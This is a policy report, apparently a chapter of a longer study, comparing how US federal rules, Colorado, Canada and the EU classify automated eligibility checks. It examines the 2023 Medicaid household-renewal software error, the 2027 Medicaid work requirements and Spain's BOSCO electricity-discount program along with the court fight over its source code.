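US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal force or materially affects certain interests, such as access to critical government services. A use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it. As in the EU, software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI, so it has no tier.

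Much of the memorandum applies well to procedural checks. It covers actions as well as decisions, so an agency can't easily argue that nothing happened because no official considered the merits of a case. OMB's list of uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact includes the "ability to apply for" critical federal benefits and, in the same entry, control of access to online benefit services by means such as signature matching. OMB's discussion of risk also includes cases where it isn't apparent that a decision took place, such as when an AI application "silently declines to take an action", which is close to a description of a wrongful exclusion.

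The presumption, however, covers only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for an agency's decision or action, and an agency can rebut it without OMB's consent by concluding that the AI does not play that role. The official who reaches this conclusion writes down the reasons and notifies the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must publish a summary and give OMB the determination on request.

An agency must test a high-impact system before launch, assess its impact, have someone outside the development team review that assessment, monitor the system in use, train its operators, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. OMB wants the tests to reflect "expected real-world outcomes". For a completeness check, that should mean measuring how many valid claims the check sends back, although OMB does not say so. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system.

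An agency can also keep a system in the high-impact tier but drop some of the duties. The chief AI officer may waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes the immigration benefits agency USCIS, gave its chief AI officer broader powers in a directive that took effect in September 2026. The officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and never expire. However, the waivers must be consistent with government-wide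 policy, so OMB's rules on renewing and publishing waivers should still apply to high-impact systems.

The government says this design is meant to concentrate effort where AI could affect people's rights or safety. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), a single high-impact category identifies the uses that need extra care, while accountability otherwise follows the existing process for government IT, "instead of creating new layers of approvals". The aim is reasonable if agencies can tell which systems belong in the category.

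### How agencies have classified their systems

The US federal inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI, excluding those of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies classed 12% of them as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The figure was roughly 16% the year before, under the Biden administration's two categories for systems that affect rights or safety. Agencies also reported 110 uses that they had presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution found that many of these determinations relied on the "principal basis" wording, which she considers extremely narrow.

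Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process. Her test would be harder to evade, but it might also cover tools that only label pages or search a file. Agencies would then spend time on assessments that make little difference to applicants.

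FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS's January 2026 inventory included 51 active uses that it classed as high-impact and 46 that it had presumed to be high-impact but determined were not. One of the 46 is a Palantir tool that extracts information from records for deportation officers. DHS's reason was that the outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. But officers can act on an address. If a plain data output is enough to keep a system out of the high-impact tier, most procedural checks could stay out too, since they produce labels such as "duplicate" or "page missing".

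FedScoop reported in 2024 that USCIS uses machine learning to tag unlabelled pages within an application. *What employers should know about USCIS's use of artificial intelligence*, a post by Alma, a company that sells immigration services, describes a tool in the DHS inventory that sorts scanned evidence for officers in this way. By the reasoning DHS applied to the Palantir tool, a page tag would not be a principal basis for any decision. That is fair if officers look through the whole file before concluding that a document is missing. If they rely on the tags, one wrong tag could make a valid application look incomplete.

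The Department of Veterans Affairs has put far more of its systems in the high tier. GovExec (2026) counted 445 high-impact uses across the government, 215 of them at Veterans Affairs. Those 215 include a "VoiceBot" for call centres. A veteran who can't get past a voicebot may never submit a claim, so it can affect claims without deciding them. Another agency might have called the same voicebot a support tool and left it out of the high tier. The number of high-impact systems at an agency therefore depends partly on how its officials interpret the test.

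Deadlines may also affect which systems agencies label high-impact. FedScoop reported that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, in some cases removing the high-impact label. Some of those labels may have been wrong, but agencies also had a strong reason to reconsider them, because keeping a label meant meeting the requirements or switching the system off.

The high-impact label affects what the public can learn. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies have to answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for high-impact systems in full operation. None of the questions requires an error rate. Agencies may also report some common uses collectively, including AI that prioritises and categorises incoming emails, unless a particular use is high-impact. If claimants send documents to an office by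 email, such a tool could misplace a valid claim, and the inventory might show only that the agency sorts email with AI.

Even the high-impact label doesn't guarantee that the protections exist. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* found that details of how agencies manage these systems' risks are often missing or marked "in-progress", including for systems already in operation. In January 2026, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was using Mobile Fortify, a high-impact app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records. FedScoop reported that the agency had not finished the impact assessment or set up an appeal process.

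### Guidance on missing documents

The clearest American guidance on missing documents comes from federal hiring. Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, advised agencies in August 2026 on how to apply OMB's test. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, considers AI that reviews a candidate's file for missing documents before a final job offer. He regards this as typically not high-impact, on these conditions:

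- the AI tells a human resources official that something may be missing, so that the agency can follow up;
- someone checks any flag that could remove the candidate against the source documents;
- the output has no influence on the candidate's ranking, rating or performance-based eligibility.

Kupor's reason is that approving, delaying or withholding an offer affects a person's access to employment, so any action against a candidate must be based on the documents themselves. This treats delay as a harm and is stricter than the European Commission's incomplete-forms example, which has no such conditions.

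This arrangement resembles a pass-only check, an automated check that can approve a case or send it to a person but cannot reject it. Kupor goes further in one respect, because an official must still certify that the file is in order even when nothing is flagged. For AI that checks eligibility documents, he writes that the agency must treat the system as high-impact if officials simply ratify its output without examining the record. He also recommends using samples to check the system's accuracy, with particular attention to determinations that would remove an applicant. Neither OMB's memorandum nor Canada's scoring guide is as direct in telling agencies to look for wrongful exclusions.

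This guidance is of limited help to benefit claimants. It covers job applicants, and although Kupor consulted OMB, his assessments are not official OMB determinations. He also wants agencies to adopt AI faster, and he supplies a template for officials to complete when they determine that a system is not high-impact. An official could complete it in good faith without knowing whether busy staff open the flagged files.

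### Colorado's exclusion

Colorado's 2024 AI law took an approach closer to the EU's. It treated systems as high-risk if they made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as whether to provide an essential government service. But it excluded systems intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" and did not define that phrase.

The law's main purpose was to prevent algorithmic discrimination. This makes the exclusion easier to understand, since checking for a signature seems unlikely to discriminate. It also means the law barely addressed checks that wrongly stop valid claims from every group at the same rate.

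Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations about its effect on innovation. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, which allowed time for revisions in the next regular session. The postponement did not change the wording of the exclusion.

### A completeness checker under each test

Suppose a federal disability office installs an AI system that checks uploaded documents for a signed form, a medical report and proof of identity. If it can't find all three, it returns the application automatically. Sometimes it misses a medical report that is there. The office could instead have the AI pass its findings to a clerk, who opens the file and contacts the applicant, or use a simple program with fixed rules.

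| Test | AI returns the application | AI alerts a clerk, who checks the file | Fixed rules return the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Level I or II | Level I or II | Level I or II |
| US federal agencies | high-impact | probably not high-impact | not AI, so no tier |
| Colorado's 2024 wording | probably excluded | probably excluded | probably not AI |
| EU | possibly exempt | possibly exempt | not AI, so no tier |

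In Canada, the level depends on what the department believes applicants do after it returns their applications. Suppose the system scores 30 points outside the impact section (an invented figure). If the department assumes that applicants will simply refile, it might add 10 impact points, for a total of 24% and Level I. If it learns that many never refile, it might add 20, for 30% and Level II. A department that hasn't followed up with applicants must choose the lowest-scoring answers where it doesn't know, so Level I is more likely. The system could return applications without human involvement at either level, but Level II would require an expert review and a notice to applicants.

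Under the US federal test, the automatic version should be high-impact. It affects the ability to apply for a critical benefit, and the office returns the application solely because of the system's output. A returned application can delay a payment or end the claim, and OMB's definition covers actions with a material effect, even though the office might say it is merely asking for a document. On Kupor's reasoning, the version with a clerk would probably stay out of the high tier, as long as the clerk really checks. If the clerk just approves a daily list of returns, the system does the same thing as the automatic version and should be in the same tier.

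Colorado's wording would probably have excluded both AI versions. A lawyer could argue that a system that can return an application does more than a narrow procedural task, but the 2024 law gave no definition to support that argument.

The fixed-rules version might be the worst of the three. A program that returns every application with fewer than three attachments would turn away anyone who scanned the form and the medical report into a single file. A modern AI system would be much less likely to make that mistake. Yet an American office that switched to the cruder program would no longer be subject to OMB's AI rules, while a Canadian department would still have to score the program, monitor it and publish the assessment.

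## Automatic Medicaid renewals in the United States

In 2023, Medicaid renewal software in more than half of American states cut off health insurance for people who still qualified for it, many of them children. Each state runs Medicaid under federal rules. The software used fixed rules, not AI. The states already had enough information to renew these people's coverage, but the software still required a form from their families and dropped everyone in the family if the form wasn't returned.

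### How a renewal works

Medicaid coverage normally lasts a year, after which the state has to check whether the person still qualifies. The rules appear in CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to state officials from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees the programme. The state has to take these steps:

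1. It compares reliable information it already has, such as wage records, with the eligibility rules.
2. If the information shows that the person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage and sends a notice. The person doesn't have to sign or return anything.
3. If the information isn't enough, the state sends a renewal form that asks only for what is missing. Children, parents and other adults who qualify by income have at least 30 days to return it.
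4. If the form doesn't come back, the state can end the coverage after at least ten days' notice, and the person can ask for a hearing. Someone who returns the form within 90 days of losing coverage does not need to apply again from the beginning.

Officials call the first two steps an "ex parte" renewal, meaning the state acts without involving the enrollee. Losing coverage at the fourth step is a procedural disenrolment, which means the state ended coverage because the renewal was incomplete, not because it found the person ineligible.

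The data match can lead to a loss of coverage, even though it cannot reject anyone by itself and so resembles a pass-only check. Medicaid sends unresolved cases back to the enrollee instead of to an official. If she doesn't respond because she has moved or doesn't understand the form, she loses her coverage.

### One family with two income limits

CMS explained the 2023 error with a hypothetical family. Maria, 35, lives with her son John, 4. According to state records, their household income is 200% of the federal poverty level, an official income threshold that depends on family size. Their state's Medicaid program covers adults up to 133% of that level and children up to 210%.

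John is under his limit, so the state must renew his coverage at once. Maria is over hers, so the state sends her a form to check whether she qualifies in some other way. If she ignores it, she loses her coverage, but John keeps his.

The faulty software checked the family's eligibility as a unit. Because the data could not confirm that Maria was still eligible, the software sent a form that covered both her and John, and when nobody returned it, the software ended John's coverage too. A parent in Maria's position might well ignore the form, since she may know that she earns too much to qualify and not know that her son's insurance depends on her answer.

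The state's records might be out of date. If Maria instead returned the form and it showed an income of 230% of the poverty level, which is above John's Medicaid limit, the state would have to act on the new figure. John would still be insured, because he would move to the Children's Health Insurance Program (CHIP), which in this state covers children up to 250%.

Children were the most exposed because their income limit is usually much higher than the limit for adults. In most states the limit for adults who qualify by income is 133% of the poverty level or lower, while the median limit for children is 255%. Adults could also lose coverage in the same way. CMS also describes a married couple, Martin and Tina, whose income is 90% of the poverty level, low enough for them and their daughter to qualify. The state needs more information about Martin, such as his residency or immigration status.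 If it treats the family as a unit and he doesn't reply, Tina and the daughter lose their coverage even though the question concerns only him.

In its August announcement, CMS (2023) attributed the problem to state systems that were "programmed incorrectly". The error could occur even when the data match was accurate, because the mistake lay in what the software did next. A tester who only compared the income figures in the software with the wage records would therefore have missed it.

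### How federal officials found the error

For three years during the COVID-19 pandemic, states could not end people's Medicaid coverage. Enrolment grew from 71 million in February 2020 to 94 million in April 2023 (Lieb, 2023, *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half-million people after computer errors*). When the freeze ended that spring, states began reviewing everyone's eligibility, which officials called "unwinding". While monitoring these reviews, CMS discovered that several states were renewing whole households at once.

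On 30 August 2023, CMS wrote to every state and gave them two weeks to check their systems. Any state with the error had to stop the affected procedural disenrolments, restore people's coverage from the day it ended, and repair the software. CMS could fine states that did not comply and withhold their extra pandemic funding.

By 21 September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the problem. CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) estimated that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. More than half were in three states. Nevada and Pennsylvania each estimated that over 100,000 people might have lost coverage, and New York reported about 70,000, including 41,000 children, in June, July and August alone. The numbers were much smaller elsewhere, with about 4,800 people in Massachusetts, none of them children, and no more than a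 couple of thousand in Nebraska.

The national figure is a rough estimate of wrongful exclusions. It could be too low, because some states were still working out how many people they had dropped. It could also be too high, because a state that could not quickly tell which family members it had wrongly dropped had to reinstate the entire household, and some of those people may not have been wrongly dropped.

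Several state Medicaid directors said they hadn't known they were doing anything wrong. Cindy Beane, who ran West Virginia's programme and led the national association of Medicaid directors, told Lieb it was "never clear that this was against the rule". The regulation's wording weakens her claim, since it requires states to renew "the individual" when the data allow it. But the federal government hadn't noticed the problem earlier either, although the renewal rules had been in effect since 2014.

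It is uncertain how long the error had existed. NAMD, the directors' association, said that the issue had "not emerged previously", which could mean that it was new or, as seems more likely, that nobody had noticed it. Beane's remark implies that West Virginia had worked this way for a long time, and the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Breaking News*, posted the day of the CMS letter, suggests that the error had been causing people to lose coverage improperly for a decade.

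Medicaid enrollees get advance notice and can appeal, so they are better protected than an applicant whose benefit form is simply returned by post. But the right to a hearing may not have exposed the state's error. The notice would have correctly stated that a parent had failed to return a form. To object, she would have needed to know that the state should not have required the form to renew her child's coverage.

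The Georgetown researchers point out that officials could have detected the error from renewal figures. Children have higher income limits than adults, so the data should confirm eligibility for a larger share of children. If a state automatically renews children and adults at the same rate, or drops them for procedural reasons at the same rate, it is probably testing households rather than individuals. Officials could make that comparison without reopening files if they kept separate figures for children. In August 2023, the researchers were still urging the government to require those figures.

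### The larger number who lost coverage over paperwork

The half a million people affected by the software error were a small part of those who lost Medicaid over paperwork in 2023. In total, more than 7 million people had lost coverage by September. Healthcare Dive, citing the health research organisation KFF, reported that 73% of disenrolments were procedural in states with available data. If that share held nationally, about 5 million people had lost coverage without being found ineligible, ten times as many as the software error accounts for.

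A state could avoid the error by automating very little. Texas told CMS that it was assessing people individually, and it does not appear in the total. But according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*, Texas was renewing hardly anyone automatically and had already ended coverage for 500,000 to 750,000 children. Those losses came mostly from the lack of automatic renewal and may have included more wrongful exclusions than the faulty software caused in all 30 jurisdictions.

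Nobody knows exactly how many of the people who lost coverage for procedural reasons still qualified. Federal analysts projected from enrolment data that 74% of the children who lost coverage would still be eligible. That figure is what officials had reason to expect, not a count of children later found to be eligible.

*Unwinding Watch*, a running commentary by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that favours wider coverage, reports that more than 25 million people lost Medicaid during the unwinding, while total enrolment fell by only about 13 million. The think tank infers that many of those dropped were still eligible and soon re-enrolled. This is probably right, since applications rose sharply after months with many procedural disenrolments. But the difference of about 12 million must include some newcomers, and some of those who returned may have been ineligible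 when they lost coverage and qualified again later. Federal reviewers who reopen denied cases can better estimate the share who were still eligible.

States are supposed to decide most Medicaid applications within 45 days, but in June 2024 five states missed that deadline for more than 30% of applications from people who qualify by income. A family that had lost its coverage by mistake could wait longer than 45 days to get it back, and the extra applications had helped cause the delay.

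### What automatic renewal achieves when it works

When the unwinding began, states renewed about 30% of people automatically. By mid-2024 they were renewing more than 55% this way. For every 1,000 people due for renewal, the number who had to deal with a form fell from about 700 to about 450. People who are renewed automatically can't lose coverage because a form was lost in the post or returned late, so correct automation prevents wrongful exclusions as well as saving time.

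Repairs to the household error can explain only part of this increase. CMS also approved more than 400 temporary waivers, some of which made automatic renewal easier. For example, states could use income findings from the food aid programme, or renew some people with very low incomes when no database returned any income. Under the second method, states continued coverage when data was missing instead of requiring proof, so they could renew some people who no longer qualified. CMS later reviewed evidence on the accuracy of these methods and allowed states to keep several of them permanently, which suggests that wrongful renewals had not been a serious problem.

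Automatic renewal rates also vary widely by state. In preliminary figures for June 2024, 27 states renewed at least half of their enrollees automatically, but three renewed fewer than 10%.

One of the temporary remedies in the 2023 letter nearly made renewal a true pass-only check. If a household did not return its form, staff had to review the case and renew anyone who still qualified before the state could drop them. New York chose this manual review while its contractors worked on a permanent fix, and restored the affected people's coverage for another 12 months. Manual review is expensive, and CMS required it only until a state had fixed its software. But it caught the people whom the data match should have renewed, whether or not their parents had returned the form.

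Other faults remained. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, found that 26 states had not been attempting automatic renewal for every group of enrollees, and that 19 did not accept renewals through all the required channels, such as phone and online. In 2024 CMS gave states until 31 December 2026 to show that they met all the federal renewal rules, one day before many of the same computer systems have to begin a harder task.

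### The work requirements of 2027

A law that President Trump signed in July 2025 makes Medicaid conditional on work for many adults aged 19 to 64, mainly those who gained coverage when their states expanded the programme to more people on low incomes. According to KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law*, 44 states, counting the District of Columbia, must apply the work requirement from 1 January 2027.

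People can meet the work requirement with 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, by studying at least half-time, or by combining such activities. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Need More Time to Prepare for Medicaid Work Requirement*, they can also qualify by earning at least $580 a month. That equals 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Some people are exempt, including those the state classes as medically frail.

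Supporters of the new Medicaid work requirements want to keep benefits for people who deserve them, and they expect to save $300 billion over a decade. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that critics fear people who meet the requirement will lose coverage because they can't manage the paperwork. Both sides therefore have reason to care how well states can tell who is working.

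States must first try to verify eligibility under the community engagement requirements using data they can already access. NASDDDS's *CMCS Issues CIB Summarizing Community Engagement Statutory Requirements* lists some sources CMS suggests, including payroll data, records of medical visits and college enrolment. If these are not enough, the state may accept the person's own statement. But Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that analysed the federal rule, notes that people can generally do this only once during a continuous period of enrolment, after which they need documents.

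All of this uses the same sort of data match as an ordinary renewal, applied to facts that are harder to find, and none of it requires AI. A steady job with a large employer will probably show up in payroll data, while cash work, caring for a neighbour or volunteering at a church may leave no record. A person who is too ill to work but rarely sees a doctor may lack the medical claims that would prove it.

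The law also requires most of these adults to renew every six months. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 people meet the work requirement and a state's data confirm 80% of them. The other 20,000 have to send proof, and 15% of those fail to do so in time. The state would then wrongly exclude 3,000 people, or 3%. If better data confirmed 90%, the rate would fall to 1.5%. But with two renewals a year and a 3% risk each time, about 5.9% of people who meet the requirement would lose coverage at least once that year. More frequent checks could therefore cancel out much of the benefit of better matching.

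States have been buying the technology, and Governing's *Medicaid Work Requirements Are Becoming an IT Challenge for States* (2026) reported that they were spending millions on the changes. A KFF survey found that 18 states planned to add data sources to automate more of the checks, while half had not yet decided. States have had little time to prepare. An official in Arizona's Medicaid programme told lawmakers early in 2026 that the state had "a very, very short runway", and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) named data matching as one of the biggest difficulties. The detailed federal rule did not appear until June.

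Arizona has already had trouble with similar rules for food aid, which the same law tightened. The number of recipients there fell by about 50% between June 2025 and August 2026, compared with 14% nationally. State officials blamed their own difficulties implementing the new requirements and did not mention AI. Some of those people will have become ineligible under the stricter rules, so the fall does not measure wrongful exclusion. But eligibility alone is unlikely to explain a drop more than three times the national one.

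### Earlier experience in Arkansas and Georgia

Arkansas is the clearest warning about requiring Medicaid recipients to prove they work, because most of the people who lost coverage under its online reporting system were probably still eligible. That system did not use AI. Axios' *Medicaid work rules coming nationwide, echoing Arkansas rollout* (2025) describes a newer proposal by the state to use data matching to identify people who are not meeting the work requirement.

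Such a system can do better than the old one if it uses data to confirm that people work, but it becomes dangerous if the state treats a missing record as evidence that they don't. Arkansas later told KFF that it would begin with a "soft implementation" in 2026, during which nobody would lose coverage.

Georgia has had a Medicaid work requirement since 2023 (George, 2026, *How to Meet the Medicaid Work Requirement*). Its programme was for adults who had not previously qualified for Medicaid, and only a few thousand had enrolled by the end of the first year. People who failed the check had no coverage to lose, so a count of disenrolments would miss them. Low enrolment also does not show how many people outside the programme were working but could not prove it.

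In 2019 a federal judge set aside the government's approval of the Arkansas requirement, ruling that officials had not properly considered how many people would lose coverage. An appeals court agreed the following year. Officials had chosen to approve that requirement as an experiment, but Congress has now written the requirement into law, so the same argument would not defeat it.

Opponents can still challenge the way CMS carries out the law, and the June 2026 rule is at issue in *Massachusetts v. Oz*. Patricia Dennis, an official responsible for implementing the law in Arizona, gave evidence on a request for a temporary court order. She states that CMS published the rule on 1 June with an effective date of 31 July, which left five months before the requirement was due to start (Dennis, 2026, in *Massachusetts v. Oz 2026.06.29 Declarations re Motion for Preliminary Injunction*).

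### The six-month reprieve

CMS partly accepted the argument about time, announcing on 13 November 2026 that states could delay the consequences of the work requirement until the end of June 2027. States that choose this option must still check whether people meet the requirement, but they do not deny or end coverage for those who fail only that test. CMS also urged every state to test how its systems handle missing, outdated or conflicting information.

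By 24 November, about a dozen states had said they would use the extra time, and the others have until 11 December to decide. Iowa, which planned to start on 1 December, declined.

The reprieve gives states an unusual chance to find wrongful exclusions before they cause harm. A state could list everyone its system would have rejected, phone a sample, and find out how many were working or exempt. If most were, the state could fix its data matching before July. States would need to plan this soon, because people will be easiest to reach while they are still enrolled.

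California plans to add an automated step to its eligibility system. According to the state's health care department (DHCS, 2026), the system will first look for an exemption and then for evidence that the person meets the requirement. If it finds neither, it will keep the person covered without any action by a caseworker, as long as they meet Medicaid's other conditions. This is a rare case of an office using automation to stop a failed check from ending a claim.

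Jennifer Wagner of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities would prefer a full delay or repeal of the Medicaid work requirement. In *States Can Use Temporary Reprieve to Reduce Harm From Medicaid Work Requirement*, she warns that states may not have time to rewrite the notices they already planned to send. People could read that they need to prove they work, assume they no longer qualify, and never apply or renew.

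The reprieve protects people who don't send in proof of work, but California's enrollees must still complete the rest of their renewal and answer questions about income and residence. Someone who throws away the whole packet because of the page about work could still lose her coverage for not returning the form, as families did in 2023.

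## Spain's BOSCO software for electricity discounts

Spain's government uses a program called BOSCO to check who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The program applies fixed rules and is not AI. In 2019 Civio, a non-profit foundation in Madrid that investigates public bodies, revealed that BOSCO was refusing people who were entitled to the discount. Unlike American officials, who could order every state to inspect its Medicaid software, Civio had no power to order an inspection. It spent seven years trying to get BOSCO's source code.

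### Who gets the discount

The discount, or *bono social*, dates from 2009. The electricity companies fought it in court, and after a ruling in 2016 the government had to tighten the conditions. Existing recipients had to register again by the end of 2018. The competition regulator, CNMC (2018), put the discount at 25% or 40% of the bill. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Spain*, someone earning less than 940 euros a month would save 85 euros a year, and someone earning less than 470 would save 137, which is at least 2.4% of their annual income.

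The ministry's guide, MITECO's *Preguntas frecuentes*, lists several ways to qualify for the discount, including having a low income or receiving only the minimum pension. Officially recognised large families qualify whatever they earn. About 1.7 million people had the discount in October 2025, according to Selectra's *Radiografía del bono social eléctrico en 2025*. Two-thirds of them qualified through income, 26% as large families and 4.5% as pensioners on the minimum pension.

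### How BOSCO checks an application

An applicant sends her form to an electricity company, not to the ministry. On the form from one supplier, BASER, she declares that she is a private individual, the electricity is for her main home, and she has the regulated tariff or will switch to it. Under a 2017 order in the official gazette (BOE, 2017), the company then uses BOSCO, an application on the ministry's website, to check whether she qualifies.

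BOSCO looks the applicant up in government databases, including those of the tax agency and Social Security. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the dispute, mentions data on income, family and employment, disability, and whether the person is a victim of gender violence or terrorism. The program checks the data against the legal conditions and sends the company an answer. If the databases hold too little information, the result is "impossible to calculate", and the applicant has to send documents.

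BOSCO replaces a decision on the merits with a procedural check. It tests entitlement to the discount solely by matching data, and Civio argued that the regulations give officials no part in the outcome. The first court to hear the case disagreed, holding that an administrative body makes the decision and merely uses BOSCO at one stage of the procedure. A supplier of AI software could use similar reasoning to claim the exemption in Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act.

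### The people it wrongly refused

Civio found the errors while helping people apply. In 2018 it worked with the CNMC on a simple online tool that told people whether they qualified, and by Civio's count its campaign helped more than 300,000 people. Anyone who qualified according to the tool but was refused by BOSCO had good reason to suspect a mistake. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) describes dozens of calls from people who had been wrongly refused. Civio asked the ministry for information about the software, and the documents it received showed that BOSCO was turning down eligible applicants.

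Widows were one of the groups. AlgorithmWatch gives the example of a retired widow who applies based on low income but earns slightly too much. BOSCO would reject her automatically, even though her status as a pensioner might still entitle her to the discount. The Social Security database may well have held the information that would have qualified her. The states involved in the Medicaid error also already had the data they needed.

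BOSCO also asked large families to consent to an income check, which, according to Civio, the law did not require. A large family needs to show its income only if it wants the higher discount. On one supplier's web form, Curenergía's *Request for Subsidised Rate*, a family with a valid certificate gets 25% off and has to authorise an income check only to get 40%. If BOSCO demanded consent from everyone, a family that wanted only the 25% discount could be refused for not authorising a check that had no bearing on its entitlement.

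Both errors came from how the ministry had turned the law into a program. Missing data caused a separate problem. The first court pointed out that "impossible to calculate" is not a refusal, since the applicant can still prove her case with documents, but people can drop out at that step, as they did in Medicaid renewals.

The first court also dismissed Civio's claim that BOSCO made mistakes, saying the ministry's documents showed how the program worked and that it worked correctly. But Civio had found the errors in documents from the same ministry, and says it worked with the authorities to reduce them. The ministry would have had little reason to cooperate if there had been nothing to fix. Still, the evidence for the errors comes mainly from Civio, and it doesn't show how many people they affected.

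### How many refusals were wrong

AlgorithmWatch reported that close to 1.5 million people had the discount under the new rules by the end of 2018. The old scheme had covered 2.4 million, and an estimated 4.5 million met the new conditions. More than half a million people had applied and been refused. Civio's 2019 figures show 1.1 million recipients out of 5.5 million potential recipients.

BOSCO cannot explain most of the gap between the number of people eligible for the discount and the number who had it, which was three million. Even if all half a million refusals were wrong, they would explain only about a sixth of it. AlgorithmWatch suggests that some people had never heard of the discount, that the paperwork put others off, and that some wealthy large families may not have bothered to apply.

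Nobody has established how many of the refusals were wrong. Suppose that 10% of them were, and that everyone who got the discount was entitled to it. BOSCO would then have wrongly excluded 50,000 people, and the wrongful exclusion rate would be 3.2%. If half the refusals were wrong, the rate would be 14.3%. The published totals fit either assumption. They also omit people whose result was "impossible to calculate" and don't show how many of them later sent documents.

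### What a refused applicant could do

BOSCO's answer did not include reasons. A refused applicant could challenge the decision, first with the administration and then in court, but she had to guess what was wrong with it. The widow in AlgorithmWatch's example could have applied again as a pensioner if she had known that BOSCO had checked only her income. The electricity company could not tell her, because it had received the same unexplained answer.

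A lawyer would also have cost far more than the 85 or 137 euros at stake, so almost everyone would have been rational to give up, even if they were sure they were right. The small sum is an argument for treating such a check as low-risk, but it also makes it unlikely that anyone will take an error to court.

### Seven years in court

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, its source code and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, Spain's freedom of information authority.

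The ministry told the Council that source code was not public information, because a program is neither content nor a document. It also argued that disclosure would endanger national security, public security and personal data, and that others could copy a program that belonged to the state. In February 2019 the Council ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the code. The Council found that the ministry had barely explained the security risk, but accepted that intellectual property law protected the code.

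Civio went to court and lost twice. In December 2021 the first court accepted both the security and intellectual property arguments. It relied on a report by the head of the government IT unit that runs BOSCO, who warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws and use them to get into other government databases, mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers, or pose as the ministry to commit fraud. In a second report, the National Cryptologic Centre said that publishing any program's source code makes its weaknesses more serious. The National High Court upheld the decision in April 2024.

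Both courts also doubted that anyone needed the code to protect applicants' rights, because a person wrongly refused by BOSCO can appeal, and a judge will compare the decision with the law, not with the program. This argument is good if people do appeal, but weak when the refusal gives no reasons and the discount is worth 85 euros a year. Even a successful appeal would correct only one case and leave the program unchanged.

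In January 2025 Civio appealed to the Supreme Court, asking for the whole code or, failing that, only the part that decides who qualifies. Releasing only that part would have addressed much of the security concern, since the decision rules can probably be separated from the code that connects to the tax and Social Security databases. The Transparency Council, which had originally refused to release the code, no longer opposed Civio.

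### The Supreme Court's answer

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025 and ordered the release of the source code. Civio (2025) reports that the judges criticised the lower courts for taking the two security reports at face value without weighing them against the public interest. If the general risk of publishing code were enough to justify refusal, the government could refuse every request for source code.

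On intellectual property, the court said the government had shown only a "mere risk of potential harm". The state owned BOSCO and did not sell it, so the protection was weaker than it would be for a company's product. On security, the court accepted that disclosure could carry risks but thought that developers could generally foresee them and design the software accordingly. It added that outside scrutiny might uncover weaknesses that the government had missed. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) adds that the court distinguished the code from applicants' personal data, which Civio had not asked for. (FSFE campaigns for governments to publish their software.)

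The judges gave particular weight to the fact that BOSCO decides automatically, gives no reasons, and can repeat a single mistake across thousands of applications. The court called this repetition a "multiplier effect". It also noted that no independent authority supervised such programs.

The judgment rests on the right to public information, so it applies even though BOSCO is not AI, and it also applies to other simple programs that have no risk tier under the EU's AI Act. The judgment lets outsiders look for errors but doesn't require the ministry to look for them.

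### What has happened since

Civio won the case but was still waiting for the code at the end of 2025, according to its annual report, which lists enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. Vink (2026), in *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, describes a 25,000-euro grant that Civio is using to document how public bodies resist the ruling and to prepare new requests, including for programs in social security and employment services. Vink's account, from August 2026, doesn't mention delivery of the BOSCO code or any findings from it.

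The rules BOSCO applies may also change. In February 2026 the government adopted a strategy that proposes to narrow which households can get the discount (MITECO, *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia Nacional contra la Pobreza Energética 2026-2030*, 2026). If large families, who now qualify at any income, had to meet an income limit, many more applications would depend on income data, and the ministry would have to rewrite part of the software.

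A change like that could make the code less useful for investigating old refusals. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in use. If the ministry releases only the current version, it may show that the errors are gone without revealing whom the 2018 version turned away.

### What the documents, the code and the case records can reveal

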